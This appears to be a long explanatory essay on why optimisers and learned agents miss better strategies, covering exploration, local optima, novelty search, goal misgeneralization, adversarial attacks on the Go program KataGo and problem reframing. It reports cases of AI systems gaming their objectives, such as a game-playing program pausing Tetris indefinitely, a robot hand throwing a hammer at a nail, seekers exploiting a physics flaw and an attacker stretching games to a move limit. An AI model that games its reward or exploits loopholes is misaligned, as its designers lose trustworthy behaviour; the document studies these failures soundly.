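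A reward the agent already has can make a short search exponentially long. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) models an animal that starts at a small food source on a line, with a larger source some distance away and nothing in between. With probability ε the animal moves to a random neighbouring place, and otherwise it moves back towards the best food it has found.

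If ε is 0.1, their rules imply an average of 1.5 million steps to reach food that is five places away, and 3.8 trillion if it is ten places away. An animal that always moved at random would take an average of 25 steps for the first distance and 100 for the second. Both animals cross the same empty ground, but the ε-greedy one keeps turning back towards the food it already knows about.

Wolfe and Plotkin also calculate which value of ε yields the most food over time, counting food lost while searching and giving less weight to later food. When the distant source is 2.5 times as rich and ten places away, the best value is zero. Some exploration is worthwhile if the source is five times as rich, or only five places away. An animal that never finds the larger source may therefore be doing as well as it can. Designers who care only about the final policy have less reason to accept that result,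 because they lose little except computing time when an agent gives up reward during training.

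## Better strategies that lie behind worse ones

The animal in Wolfe and Plotkin's model had only empty ground between it and the richer food, a plateau on which the score gives no direction. Often an optimiser has to cross a valley instead, which is a run of lower-scoring strategies between its current strategy and a better one. At the edge of a valley, every small change towards the better strategy lowers the score, so following the score leads away from it.

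*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when someone pulls. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which seems to make matters worse. An optimiser that scored each attempt by how far apart the fingers were would keep pulling.

A strategy's neighbourhood is the set of strategies an optimiser can reach from it in a single change. A strategy is a local optimum if nothing in its neighbourhood scores higher, and a global optimum if nothing anywhere does. An objective is deceptive for an optimiser if following the score upwards leads away from the best strategy. Lehman and Stanley also use the word more loosely, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary search fails to solve in a reasonable time. Deception in this looser sense can't explain why a search fails,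 because every failure would count as deception.

Suppose four strategies in a row earn 5, 3, 1 and 8 points, and an optimiser starts at the 5 and accepts only changes that raise its score. If it can move at most two places at a time, it stays at the 5, because it can reach only the 3 and the 1. If it can move three places, it goes straight to the 8. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether the 5 is a local optimum depends on which moves the optimiser can make.

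Allowing larger moves takes much more computation, because the neighbourhood grows quickly. A sequence of 60 presses on four buttons has 180 neighbours that differ from it in one press and 923,940 that differ in exactly three.

Another way across is to accept an occasional loss. Simulated annealing accepts a change that loses Δ points with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. With this rule, an optimiser that tries a random neighbouring place at each step takes 148 steps on average to get from the 5 to the 8 when T is 1, and about 6,200 when T is 0.5. Lehman and Stanley point out that such methods can still fail if a problem has many local optima.

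Neighbouring strategies can look very different to a person. Changing one button press can pause a game or send a character off a cliff. Turning round and going back is a single idea to a person, but it may take hundreds of correct presses. A strange strategy can therefore be in an optimiser's neighbourhood while an ordinary one is far outside it.

### A program that plays Nintendo games

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that found both glitches and dead ends. Murphy wrote the paper for a humorous conference, but the program is real. It plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, without being told what any game is about.

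The program first works out an objective from a short recording of a person playing. For Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs to the right past pits and enemies, the recording lasted about 4,000 frames, or just over a minute. The console has 2,048 bytes of main memory, which store values such as the score and Mario's position. Murphy assumed that winning means increasing some of these values.

Single numbers are not enough, because the level number drops back to 1 whenever Mario enters a new world. The program therefore looks for ordered lists of bytes and compares them the way a dictionary orders words. It compares the worlds first, and the levels only if the worlds are the same. It builds many lists from different parts of the recording and gives more weight to those that rise most from the first frame to the last.

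The program then searches for button presses that raise the heavily weighted lists. Murphy first had it try all 256 combinations of the eight buttons for one frame and keep the best. At best, Mario twitched on the spot, because one frame of input rarely changes anything in the next frame. Murphy then made each move a block of 10 frames copied from the recording, so that a single move could be "hold right" or "hold right and jump". This worked better, but Mario still ran into enemies and failed to clear tall pipes.

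The final version looks further ahead. It keeps 40 possible continuations of the game, each between 50 and 800 frames long, or about 1 to 13 seconds. It repeats these steps:

1. It takes the first 10 frames of each continuation as a candidate for the next move, and adds random blocks if there are duplicates.
2. It plays each candidate on a simulated console, follows it with each of the 40 continuations in turn, and scores the memory at the end.
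3. It commits to the candidate with the best outcomes, counting only the gains, since it can choose later which continuation to follow.
4. It discards the worst continuations and replaces them with random ones or variations on the best.

Each sixth of a second of play can require up to 1,600 simulated continuations, and a powerful desktop computer needed about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play.

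This search found a glitch in Super Mario Bros. that helped Mario reach a high platform. Mario bounced off one enemy and rose into the feet of another, which should have killed him. But he had just started to fall, and the game treats contact with an enemy during a fall as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. The second bounce carried him up to the platform. The program could find the glitch without knowing this rule because it only had to try a continuation in which the jump happened to work.

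The same search played very badly at Tetris, in which the player packs falling pieces together to complete and clear rows. Murphy calls its placement of pieces "worse than random", and it never cleared a row. He suspects that it stacked pieces as fast as it could because the game awards a few points for each one that lands. Careful packing earns nothing extra until it completes a row, which takes at least three well-placed pieces because a row is ten squares wide and a piece covers four.

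The program paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and left it paused. The Start button was among its moves because Murphy had used it in the recording. Pausing took one press, whereas clearing the stack would by then have taken a long series of good placements.

Pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles. When its character was in danger, the program paused for about a thousand frames and kept replacing its continuations until it found a good one, then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy thinks the paused game still looked like modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

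In Pac-Man, the program dodged ghosts very precisely but died with 13 dots left to eat on the first level. By then, none of the continuations it considered reached a dot. A person would have seen the dots across the screen and headed for them.

The same search procedure accounts for the stomp, the stacking, the pauses and the lost dots. It finds whatever raises the inferred score within about 13 seconds, using blocks of button presses that a person has already made. It can therefore find a glitch that raises the score in that time as easily as a normal jump, but it cannot detect the benefit of a sensible plan that takes longer.

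In the second level of Super Mario Bros., the better route is worse at first. Four coins sit on a ledge that leads to a dead end, and the way forward is below, among enemies. Mario jumped up for the coins, then pushed against the wall until time ran out. A bug in the game helped to keep him there by letting the screen scroll slightly, which looked like progress although he was getting nowhere.

Murphy spent about six weekends trying to get Mario off the ledge. He had the program go back several hundred frames and try changing what it had done, for example by swapping left with right, but Mario stayed on the ledge. Correcting an error in the weights helped. The error had favoured lists whose values were already high on the first frame of the recording. With it corrected, Mario took the coins, jumped down almost at once and finished the level.

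The search had been able to leave the ledge, but a badly weighted objective kept it there. Murphy came to believe that better objectives mattered more than a cleverer search. He ran the corrected version only about three times on that level, though it succeeded each time. He had also tuned the whole program on this game, and his explanations of its behaviour in the other games are guesses from watching it play.

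### Selecting for difference instead of progress

A search can get stuck because of its objective, and one response is to ignore the objective when selecting candidates. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, an evolutionary method, selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. It checks whether a candidate has solved the task only to determine when the search should end.

They tested it on simulated robots in mazes. Each robot has a small neural network that receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions and a rough compass bearing to the goal. The search changes the network's connections and gradually adds new ones. In the ordinary version, a robot gets a higher fitness score the closer it finishes to the goal. The mazes have dead ends that run close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one can score better than a robot halfway along the correct route.

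Novelty search uses the finishing position too, but compares it with where other robots finished. A robot's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the robot's behaviour, measured as its finishing position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they appeared. Once several robots have finished in a dead end, another that finishes there gets a low score, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze.

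Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that selected robots at random. The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the goal.

| Maze | Selection by distance to goal | Selection by novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

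On the medium maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal succeeded in every run, while random selection succeeded in about half. Novelty search needed only a third as many trials as selecting for closeness. On the hard maze, robots had to pass through areas much further from the goal, and selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random. The robots, the networks and the method of varying them were the same throughout, so novelty search's 36 extra successes on the hard maze came from the change in what the search rewarded.

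Novelty search, which ignored distance travelled, also did better than selection for distance at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. The robot could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. The best robots selected for novelty covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for the best robots selected for distance. More than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Falling a long way forward scores better than a clumsy first attempt at stepping, so selection for distance can discard the stepping before it becomes useful.

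But novelty search's success on the hard maze depended on the maze's walls. With two outer walls removed, a robot could wander into the empty space outside, where each slightly different direction led to a new finishing position. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Distance-based search solved it in 2, and the difference could be due to chance.

Novelty search can work even when the space of behaviours is large. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its route instead of only its last, novelty search did about as well as before. It also solved the enclosed maze when they divided the floor into only four squares and counted any two robots in the same square as identical. The open maze was hard because robots could easily differ in many ways that had nothing to do with getting through it. The agent that stood beside the flowers in Pokémon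 Red had a similar problem.

The choice of what to compare can matter more than the amount of detail. In another test, Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by each robot's distance from the goal. This measure treats two robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far from it, so a robot on the correct route may not count as novel if another has reached a dead end at the same distance. The search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search removes the misleading objective, but it still needs a designer who knows which differences are likely to lead to a solution.

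Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution after finding one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an ordinary objective to refine it. They report that Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 and found that novelty alone reached solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. Go-Explore later combined variety and score in a similar way.

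### The cheetah that ran on its back

A series of improvements can also lead a reinforcement learner to a strategy that is separated from a better one by worse ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a training run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards. Its reward is its forward speed. The trained robot moved forward while lying on its back.

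Irpan didn't track how this happened, but he offers a guess. Random actions showed that falling forward brought more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward reliably. It then found that one hard push turned the fall into a somersault that carried it a little further. Once it was regularly landing on its back, it could increase its reward by learning to wriggle along like that or to get up and run, and wriggling probably increased it sooner.

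If this guess is right, every learning step raised the reward, but together the steps led the robot away from running. To switch to running, it would have had to lose some speed while it learned to stand. The reward was for speed, and running upright would have been faster, so the robot missed a better strategy under its own objective, even though its behaviour looks like specification gaming to someone watching.

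Irpan's other example is Reacher, a two-part robot arm that has to touch a target. In one run, the network happened to start with settings that produced nearly the strongest possible force at each joint, so the arm spun at high speed. A single gentler action hardly slows a spinning arm, so the network would have needed several in a row to stop it and discover that holding still near the target earned more reward. It never did so in that run.

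Irpan believed that reward hacking was the exception and that poor local optima like these were much more common. He gave no counts, and his judgement reflects the algorithms of 2018, not current systems. But he also pointed out that failures are hard to write a story around, so a collection like Dharna and colleagues' would probably leave out an arm that spins uselessly.

### Loopholes at the end of a long path

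All this suggests that optimisers find loopholes and miss good strategies because the loopholes are easier to reach. Some cases fit this explanation well. Irpan retells an account of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. It was rewarded for how far the nail went in, so it punched the nail. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, it picked the hammer up and threw it at the nail.

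Some loopholes are far from where the optimiser starts. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earn 1 point at each step if no seeker can see any of them, and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers earn the opposite. Each game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns or loses points. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but earn no reward for doing so.

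The agents trained with PPO against copies of themselves, and the teams developed new strategies in turn.

| Team | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Run away and chase | Early in training |
| Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock it | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there first | About 110 million |
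| Seekers | Surf to the shelter on top of a box | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter | Later |

Box surfing uses a flaw in the environment. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the software allows this even when the agent is not on the ground. So if an agent stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forward, the box moves too. The seekers took a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter.

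Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the shelters, but not the surfing. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

An untrained seeker had almost no chance of surfing, which requires moving a box, climbing a ramp, getting onto the box and steering it. It also had little reason to surf, because it could find hiders on foot while they were in the open. Surfing became worthwhile only after the hiders had built shelters and locked away the ramps, and by then the seekers had learned to climb ramps.

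Competition can let an optimiser cross a valley without ever accepting a loss, because each strategy's payoff falls as opponents learn to beat it. Suppose an optimiser starts at the first strategy in a row with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 8. If an opponent learns to beat that strategy and its payoff falls to 0, moving to the 3 is an improvement. If the opponent learns to beat the second strategy as well, moving to the 1 is an improvement, and the 8 is then one place away.

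As with the combination lock, the number of steps to a loophole matters less than how many of those steps go unrewarded. If every change raises the score, the optimiser can keep each one as it finds it. If a partial set of changes lowers the score, an optimiser that keeps only improvements will throw away any progress it makes by luck.

An optimiser can therefore easily reach a loophole many steps away, as AlphaGo Zero reached new openings through millions of small discoveries, but miss a familiar strategy two steps away because the first step loses points. The hide-and-seek agents also found simpler loopholes. According to a summary by Packt Hub, when nothing penalised leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and keep running. Baker and colleagues deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside.

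It is less clear that every step towards surfing increased the seekers' reward. Baker and colleagues track how often agents moved and locked objects, but they don't measure what a seeker gained by, for example, taking a box to a locked ramp without climbing onto it. The seekers started surfing only about 270 million games after the hiders began locking the ramps, which suggests that they had to find some of the steps by luck.

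The amount and variety of experience also mattered. When the researchers used small batches for each update, the agents never learned to lock the ramps. When they varied the layout less between games, fewer strategies appeared, and hiders sometimes settled for running around with a box as a shield.

Competition also does not guarantee that there will always be a next step that is rewarded. Lehman and Stanley list several ways in which earlier contests between evolving populations stalled: both sides settled into mediocre play, both cycled through the same few strategies, or one side became so much stronger that the other could no longer learn from losing. The hide-and-seek agents got further, but Baker and colleagues doubted that the agents would find a seventh strategy without changes to the environment.

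## Blind spots in the learner and its training data

The hide-and-seek agents trained against copies of themselves, so they could learn only from situations those copies created. An agent's network also picks up some patterns more easily than others, which affects what the agent learns. Either limit can leave a gap in a strong agent's play, even when it explores widely and its reward has no flaw.

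### Several rules that fit the same data

Any set of examples is consistent with many rules. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of those rules to others. For example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the far end, so fetching the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the end without trying to pick it up.

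The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* speculates that training is more likely to find a rule that needs fewer of the network's parameters, because the other parameters are free to vary and so more settings of the network carry out that rule. The post includes no experiments, and one reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar tests but fails when conditions change. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) mentions networks that rely on a photograph's background and so give different answers for the same object in different places.

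A network may completely ignore a feature that is harder to learn when an easier one is enough. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined two pictures to make each example. A handwritten 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either picture was enough to give the right answer. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle didn't change their answers. Larger networks also ignored the vehicle, and several standard remedies didn't help. The 2026 paper reports finding networks that use the vehicle, by concentrating on the largest components of what a network has learned, so networks can learn the harder feature.

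Networks learn some kinds of pattern earlier than others. In experiments that *Position* (2026) summarises, networks first learned how the average examples of each class differ, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later patterns involving three or more features. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports that image networks first use amplitudes, which record how much coarse and fine detail a picture contains, and then phases, which record where the detail is. Once a network has learned the digits in the experiment with digits and vehicles, it makes almost no errors, so it has little left to learn from.

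Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the data:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections the rule still needs

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of corrections per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The shortcut has the shorter total until 2,250 examples, after which the better rule does. These figures are invented, but Kasetty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the order the theory predicts. If the shortcut never fails, as with the digits, the harder rule's total stays longer however much data is added.

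An agent can go through the same change. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes one that earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. It first learned to chop every tree it could, and later to chop only when more than six were left. Researchers reproduced this pattern across 256 runs.

What makes a feature easy is less clear. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several technical meanings of "simple" that are not equivalent. *Position* warns that networks may seem to prefer simple patterns only because those patterns are frequent in the data we collect. *Representation biases* (2025) supports part of this, since making a feature more common also changes what a network learns first. Training on the harder feature first narrows the gap between it and the easier one but doesn't close it. Researchers also disagree about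 whether the bias comes from training at all. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), some have found it in networks with random weights.

People have a similar bias. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 people learned to sort eight kinds of cartoon bug. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for all but two kinds. The people showed a bias towards simple rules, as did neural networks trained on the same sequences of bugs.

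### A superhuman program that loses its rings

If networks learn frequent patterns first, they may never learn a pattern that is very rare in their training. The clearest example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

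KataGo is a freely available Go program, far stronger than any human. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A tree search then examines possible continuations, and the number of visits per move measures how much it searches. KataGo learned mainly by self-play, training its network to predict the moves its search chose and the results of the games.

Self-play can leave weaknesses in a network, even though each copy gains by exploiting the other's and idealised versions provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If the proposal distribution of both copies gives almost no probability to a certain shape, the network gets almost no training in attacking or defending it.

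Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Each program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The programs started with random play against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as they improved.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker pass too and end the game. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after KataGo's last move that KataGo would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were too unlike self-play for the network to evaluate. The attacker's own network predicted the results accurately, so a network could learn to evaluate these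 positions. A rule against KataGo passing while the result could still change stopped this attack completely.

They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It places a small group that appears to be dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. This attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72 per cent of 50 games when it used 10 million. A search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

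KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that they think even someone who had played for a few months might find. More search helped in many positions, but the attacker learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that the attacker won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

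Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. A person could therefore understand and use an attack that KataGo could not reliably defend against.

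### Attackers that lose to beginners

The attackers were poor at ordinary Go, and a novice on the team beat both of them. The second attacker played the public on KGS for a month and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games. It may have lost some games because its search modelled its opponents as KataGo, although Wang and colleagues doubt that it lost many this way.

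The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the attacker, so a single scale of playing strength can't rank all three. KataGo's strength is an average over the positions that normally arise in strong play, and the attacker needed skill only in the positions that trap KataGo.

General skill at Go may not have helped an attacker find the exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) mentions an attacker that started with KataGo's own network instead of a random one. Its win rate in training stayed flat for 50 million steps, although it might have improved later. The successful attacker found a narrow exploit, but only after a great deal of search. It used about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training by Wang and colleagues' estimate, or 10 per cent by the later estimate of Tseng and colleagues.

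### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested whether training could remove this weakness. They first attacked official versions of KataGo that had been trained on rings. From December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after further training, attackers found new ways to win.

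For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they used a different type of network. The table gives some of the results, with the compute used to train each attacker shown as a share of that used to train its opponent.

| Opponent | Attack | Opponent's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
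|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring round a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
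| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring found by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New type of network | Ring attack retrained for it | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing. After Wu added positions from this attack and the December ring attack to the training, the two attacks' win rates against the May 2024 version fell to 0 and 3 per cent. The attacker with the larger ring then beat that version.

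In the nine-round experiment, the final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but a newly trained attacker could still defeat it. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. The ring attacks look so similar to people that someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations largely one at a time.

The evidence about ordinary players is weaker for these later attackers. Tseng and colleagues argue that an amateur could find the right defensive moves virtually every time, but they report no games between amateurs and these attackers. Some of the attacks were also hard for a person to carry out. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the December ring attack against KataGo at 512 visits, though at 4,096 visits he managed the larger ring on his third attempt.

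*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* distinguishes two possibilities. KataGo may almost have the right concepts, with one or two faults that training could remove, or there may always be another exploit to find. The results fall between the two. Most reliable attacks use rings, and KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, cautioned against reading much into which variant an attacker happens to find. But repeated patches had not removed the ring weakness by May 2024, and the gift attack did not depend on it.

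### Whether the network or the training is to blame

Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts the empty points round a ring of stones more than once, because information travels round the ring and the network can't detect when that information has returned to the start. The network would then greatly overestimate how safe the group is. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches, so if Wu is right, the error comes from the learner's inductive bias.

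In replies to comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, some of the attack's developers said that larger patches hadn't helped. But they had trained the networks in question on old KataGo games, which probably contained few rings. Tseng and colleagues ran a better test by training a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, through its own self-play. It played at about the level of a top professional. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games, and a retrained one won 78 per cent.

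The transformer reacted to rings themselves. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. Transformers and convolutional networks share this weakness, so convolution alone can't explain it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, but they didn't train a strong network without it, so the weakness may belong to deep learning more generally. They also cite ResTNet, which combines the two designs and is less vulnerable to rings but not immune.

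A difficult opening called the Flying Dagger gives more direct evidence about training data. Early versions of KataGo played it badly, so its developers added positions from it to its training. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions when they trained the transformer. The professional Ryan Li won his first game against the transformer after using the opening to gain a large early lead. He agreed to avoid it in the second game, which he lost.

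### What the attackers missed

The attackers also found clever strategies while overlooking others. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging many games to the 900-move limit. The program then scored the unfinished board, and they worried that the attacker could win on that score in games it would lose if play continued. When they counted such games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 per cent. Penalising them more heavily than any normal defeat reduced it to zero.

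In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against. The final attacker beat all of those versions, so better attacks existed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaker attackers got stuck refining the first method that partly worked.

The separately trained attacker in the table also stopped improving. It won only 4 per cent of its games when the defended KataGo used 4,096 visits, while the final attacker from the nine rounds won 59 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the final attacker had used about five times as much computation, including the training of its predecessors.

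### When a misjudged position counts as a missed alternative

One could object that KataGo lost because its network misjudged unfamiliar positions, as an image classifier might mislabel an unusual photograph. On this view, the losses are ordinary generalisation errors rather than cases of a search overlooking a strategy.

The objection is partly right about the search within a game. That search chooses moves by the network's estimates, so if the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, spending a move to save it doesn't improve the search's score, and the error is in those estimates. But training is also a search for policies that win at self-play. A policy that played like KataGo but saved its rings should have won at least as often, so by the definition used here it was a missed alternative. Rings were so rare in self-play, though, that it would have won hardly any more often, so the reward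 did almost nothing to steer training towards it.

A learner that fails to recognise a situation has missed an alternative only if it could have taken a different action there and done at least as well under the specified objective. Mislabelling a photograph doesn't count unless some choice depends on the label. Even then, an action can seem more available in hindsight than it was.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that accounts for hindsight. An observer who knows everything picks moments for a person of ordinary skill to take over from the program. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. They conclude that all the versions of KataGo they attacked fail, because an amateur would capture the small group inside the ring. The Flying Dagger might not count as a failure by this standard, because an ordinary player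 couldn't be expected to find the right moves either, but it could if the person taking over were a professional.

Wang and colleagues built a position that passes this test without an attacker. Black can always win by joining up several separate columns of stones. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two at once; otherwise, Black connects any pair. The joined columns eventually surround a large white group, which Black captures. When KataGo played itself from this position, it lost as Black 40 per cent of the time. The position is unlike anything in a real game, and Wang and colleagues suspect KataGo fails because the plan, though simple, allows no mistakes over a long series of moves.

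## Strategies that need the problem to be seen differently

KataGo can play on any legal point of the board, so it could always have played the moves that would have saved its rings. Some better strategies are harder to reach, because an optimiser's actions may not be able to express them at all, or may express them only as long sequences that it will almost never try. Someone or something then has to change the agent's representation of the problem, which consists of its observations, its actions and the features it has learned. Reframing is a change of representation that makes new strategies available. Psychologists have an older word for it, restructuring, which *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry* (Ohlsson, 1990) defines as a change in the representation of the current problem.

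Searching for longer doesn't change how an optimiser represents a problem. An optimiser that has tried a billion sequences of button presses and then tries another billion is still working with the same buttons. To test whether a strategy requires reframing the problem, we can hold the representation fixed and ask whether the optimiser would find the strategy if it ran for longer. If it would, within a practical amount of time, the strategy didn't require reframing.

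### A chessboard with two corners missing

A chessboard has 64 squares. If we cut off two diagonally opposite corner squares, 62 remain. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the right total area. Can they cover the board exactly?

Most people start by laying dominoes, and they get close. If 32 horizontal dominoes cover a whole chessboard, cutting off the two corners means removing only two of them, and the other 30 still cover 60 squares. But the two squares left over are never next to each other.

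The usual solution uses the colours of the squares rather than the positions of the dominoes. Opposite corners of a chessboard are the same colour. If both missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so every domino covers one square of each colour. Any arrangement of 31 dominoes would therefore cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones, so none can cover the remaining board.

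Suppose an optimiser scores each arrangement by the number of squares covered. It can reach 60, and more search won't improve on that. The answer to the puzzle is that no arrangement covers the whole board, and the optimiser could establish this only by ruling out every arrangement. That gets harder very quickly as the board grows. Dominoes can cover a complete 8-by-8 board in 12,988,816 ways and a complete 10-by-10 board in about 259 billion. The colour argument is equally short for any board with an even number of squares on each side.

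John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used this puzzle to define a creative solution in *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999). He calls a solution creative if it involves concepts that appear neither in the problem statement nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. He also warns against equating creativity with difficulty.

The warning is a good one, because a program can settle the 8-by-8 case without using colour. It fills the board one square at a time and records only which squares along its working edge are already covered. The edge has at most 2⁸ = 256 possible states at each of the 64 squares, so there are at most 16,384 records in all. A computer can work through these in a moment, though a person would find it unbearably tedious. This is also a reframing, since the program throws away the positions of the dominoes behind the edge.

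### How people come to notice the colours

In 1990 the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied how people switch from laying dominoes to counting colours. They gave each group one of four boards: a blank grid, a board with the usual alternating colours, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, or one with "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares.

People took longest with the blank grid and were quickest with "bread" and "butter". All three marked boards contain the information the argument needs, but people expect a chessboard to have colours, so they have little reason to think about them. The words "bread" and "butter" are strange enough to make people wonder what they are for. Kaplan and Simon also thought that people made progress by looking for whatever stayed the same across failed attempts. For example, the two leftover squares always match.

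According to *What makes an insight problem?*, theories that treat thinking as information processing have mostly failed to explain insight, but this work is an exception. It explains insight through the rules of thumb people follow and how easy a board makes it to notice the useful feature, without needing a special kind of sudden leap.

Prior knowledge matters too. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts were better at solving the puzzle but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. Chess players constantly have to think about the colours of squares, for example because a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on, so they presumably had less reframing to do.

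### Assumptions that the problem never made

Ohlsson gives a more detailed account of why people get stuck. They first represent a new problem based on past experience, and that representation suggests which solutions to consider. If none of those solutions works, they run out of ideas until the representation changes.

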